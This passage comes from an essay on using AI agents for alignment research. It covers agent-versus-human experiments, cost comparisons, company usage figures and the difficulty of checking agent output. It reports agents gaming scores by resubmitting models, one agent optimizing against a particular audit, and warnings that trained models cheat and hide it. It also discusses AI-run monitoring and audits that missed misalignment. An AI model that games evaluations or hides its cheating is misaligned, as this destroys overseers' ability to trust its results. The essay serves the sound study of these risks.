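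For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, all of whom had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea and earned $150 an hour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent.

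That comparison is unfair to the humans, and Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct one. The human researchers submitted their ideas without being able to test and improve them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts and, because the scores are noisy, was partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without making the model less capable, but this may be due more to the lack of a second try than to the researchers' ability.

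An agent costs about $4 an hour, almost forty times less than a person, but the gap in total cost is smaller. Running five agents for the full 48 hours costs up to $960, not counting the chips, and one human idea costs up to $1,200. A fairer comparison uses the agents' cost up to the point when they passed the best human idea, which was about $130 on average. The saving is still large, probably mostly because the agents can try so many things.

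Good human ideas didn't help the agents either. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This is evidence against the view that a team's productivity comes from a few experts' sense of direction, at least on problems of this kind. However, all the agents had read the same human research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper, and in a single test without the literature review, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29 to 21 percent. The agents relied on outsiders' work much as DeepMind's protein team had.

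"Reliably" is also a slight overstatement. The repaired models got worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They still passed the capability check because it could only detect larger drops. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance, though none of the reported methods came from cheating.

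A smaller experiment is more relevant to frontier models. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had received only some of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent. The version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that particular audit, and nobody has tested whether the improvement would survive further training.

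### Two papers that the experts rejected

The same model did much worse when it had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for, a version of the distributional shift problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and extra chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work as if reviewing it for the conference.

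The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand." The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found they didn't work, and concluded no such signal existed.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, and ran hundreds of experiments with hardly any help. Kirgis et al. had surveyed eleven colleagues beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which was too pessimistic. The agents had more trouble deciding what to do. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests and finished with more than half of their running budget unspent. Other AIs reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later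 found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had themselves spent months answering the same questions in their own way. But the papers were bad enough that a blind reviewer would probably have rejected them too. Both ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine. Repeating one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

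These results fit Dai's objection only partly. Both questions were ordinary machine learning questions, not philosophical ones, and people had answered them in a few months. So in mid-2026 the agents reached their limits on much easier problems than the ones Dai had in mind. Better models could also overcome the failure to explore without getting better at philosophy.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes between running alignment experiments, working out what alignment should aim for, and making a particular system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt thinks experiments are the most obvious fit for current AI. Chen's agents ran experiments and made particular systems more aligned, on problems where other people had already worked out what to aim for. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) similarly recommends giving AIs the tasks that have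 a checkable number, so that people have more time to decide which numbers matter. Whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models is hard to turn into a number, and Yudkowsky considers that question close to the whole problem. Someone who shares his view could accept everything Chen and colleagues found and still think almost none of that work is relevant.

### What the companies report

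Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude leads a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic produced these figures itself from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements, and that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of having AI judge AI's work.

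In July, OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in Sol's 81-page system card.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time in August on the platform Anthropic uses most. In one week of July, safety received about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the part that AI drove. If 12 percent of the agents also worked on safety, that would be 3,600 agents, six times the number of technical safety researchers McAleese counted worldwide. But an agent may contribute much less than a researcher, and the share of computing power may be a poor guide to the share of agents working on safety.

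The other 88 percent is a reason to take Dai's second worry seriously. Even if agents are equally good at safety and capabilities work, a company that uses most of them to improve its products will speed up capabilities more. Chen and colleagues have a similar concern. They think the worst failures may appear only during agentic tasks that last days. Feedback on alignment would then be harder to get than feedback on capability, so alignment would improve more slowly. In that case AI labor could greatly increase the amount of safety research and still make it less likely that anyone solves the problem in time.

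The pace may have picked up since October. Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quotes a warning in the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. About a week later, 80,000 Hours (2026) wrote in its introduction to an article about a redacted METR report that Anthropic's AI was helping to build its successor "twice as fast as a year ago." Anthropic has a legal reason to warn investors about anything that might happen, so the METR report may be better evidence, but outsiders can't see all of it.

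### Private models and public ones

An agent that runs nonstop at $4 an hour costs about $35,000 a year. Philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024 would pay for 3,100 to 3,700 such agents for a year. Safe Superintelligence could run almost 230,000 for a year if it spent all of the $8 billion it has reportedly raised. Chips for experiments would cost extra, possibly more than the agents. Output per person then mostly measures how many agents each person can afford, and a small team with enough computing power could easily run more agents than everyone else combined.

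A small team would keep that advantage only while others couldn't buy equally good agents. Kirgis and colleagues, most of whom work at universities and nonprofits, used the same model as Chen's group. Researchers with a modest budget could repeat most of Chen's experiments, though not the one on the unreleased version of Opus 4.8. In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (*A3*, 2026) had already released an agent that reduces sycophancy and other failures, along with code that anyone can use. If everyone has equally good agents, the advantage goes to whoever can pay for more of them, which is usually the rest of the world.

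A better private model can help a company's team make up for spending less than outsiders. Suppose that the useful work an agent does per dollar doubles every six months, and that the company's best private model is six months ahead of the best public one. The team then gets twice as much useful work per dollar as outsiders do. To match outsiders who spend 60 times as much, it would need a lead of almost three years. On these assumptions, an ordinary lag between private and public models helps the team, but not nearly enough for it to outproduce everyone else.

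The calculation counts a better model as more of the same labor, but a better model may also do work that earlier models can't. If the private model is the first that can answer open-ended questions well, the team that has it does all the automated research of that kind until public models can do it too. A short lead also matters more when researchers work faster. At Shulman's 1,200 times human speed, six months is equivalent to 600 years of human work. Shulman told Dai that in past arms races the follower had usually been more than a month behind, and in his scenario a month is enough to finish.

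The evidence so far suggests that a lag in access to the best models matters little for work with a clear score, since Sonnet 5 did well at repairing a model slightly more capable than itself. Nobody knows whether a lag matters for open-ended research, because no model has done such research well in a public test. A company that holds back a dangerous model, as Anthropic did when it delayed Mythos, protects the public but also keeps outside safety researchers further behind.

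### Who checks the work

Agents can already produce more research than people can read. Chen and colleagues required a short paper for each method because nobody could have inspected 1,601 methods by rerunning them. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because an expert needs days to review a paper properly. The agents had taken less than a week to do the research and write it up.

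If people have to check every result, the number of people matters again. Suppose a careful check takes three working days, so one person can do about 80 a year. A team of ten can then approve 800 results a year, however many agents it has, while 600 outsiders can approve 48,000. A better private model doesn't help the team much unless the model's results are more often right or easier to check.

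This also makes good judgment more valuable. If Yudkowsky is right that few people can recognize real progress, the outsiders' 48,000 approvals are mostly noise, and a few people with the right judgment and many agents could do more than everyone else. But someone would still have to identify those people, which is as hard as it was in 2013.

AI reviewers might remove the limit. The reviewers in Kirgis's experiment were harsh and mostly right, but both papers were bad, so the same reviewers may reject good papers too. One of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight.

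Companies already leave most of the monitoring of their agents to other AI. Mint reports that Anthropic's automatic system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and that about 50 cases a week reach a person. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or over four million for each case that reached a person. This monitoring looks for dangerous behavior, not bad research, but it is close to what Shulman proposed and Dai called risky. Automated checks can also miss serious problems. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment that severe.

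Checking an AI researcher's work is harder still if the AI is trying to look good. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to begin automating AI research within a year or two. He also warns that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to hide it better. The agents in Chen's experiment were fairly easy to catch because they weren't trying very hard to hide their cheating. A team that relies on thousands of agents that try harder could produce more research than anyone else in the world without knowing how much of it to believe.
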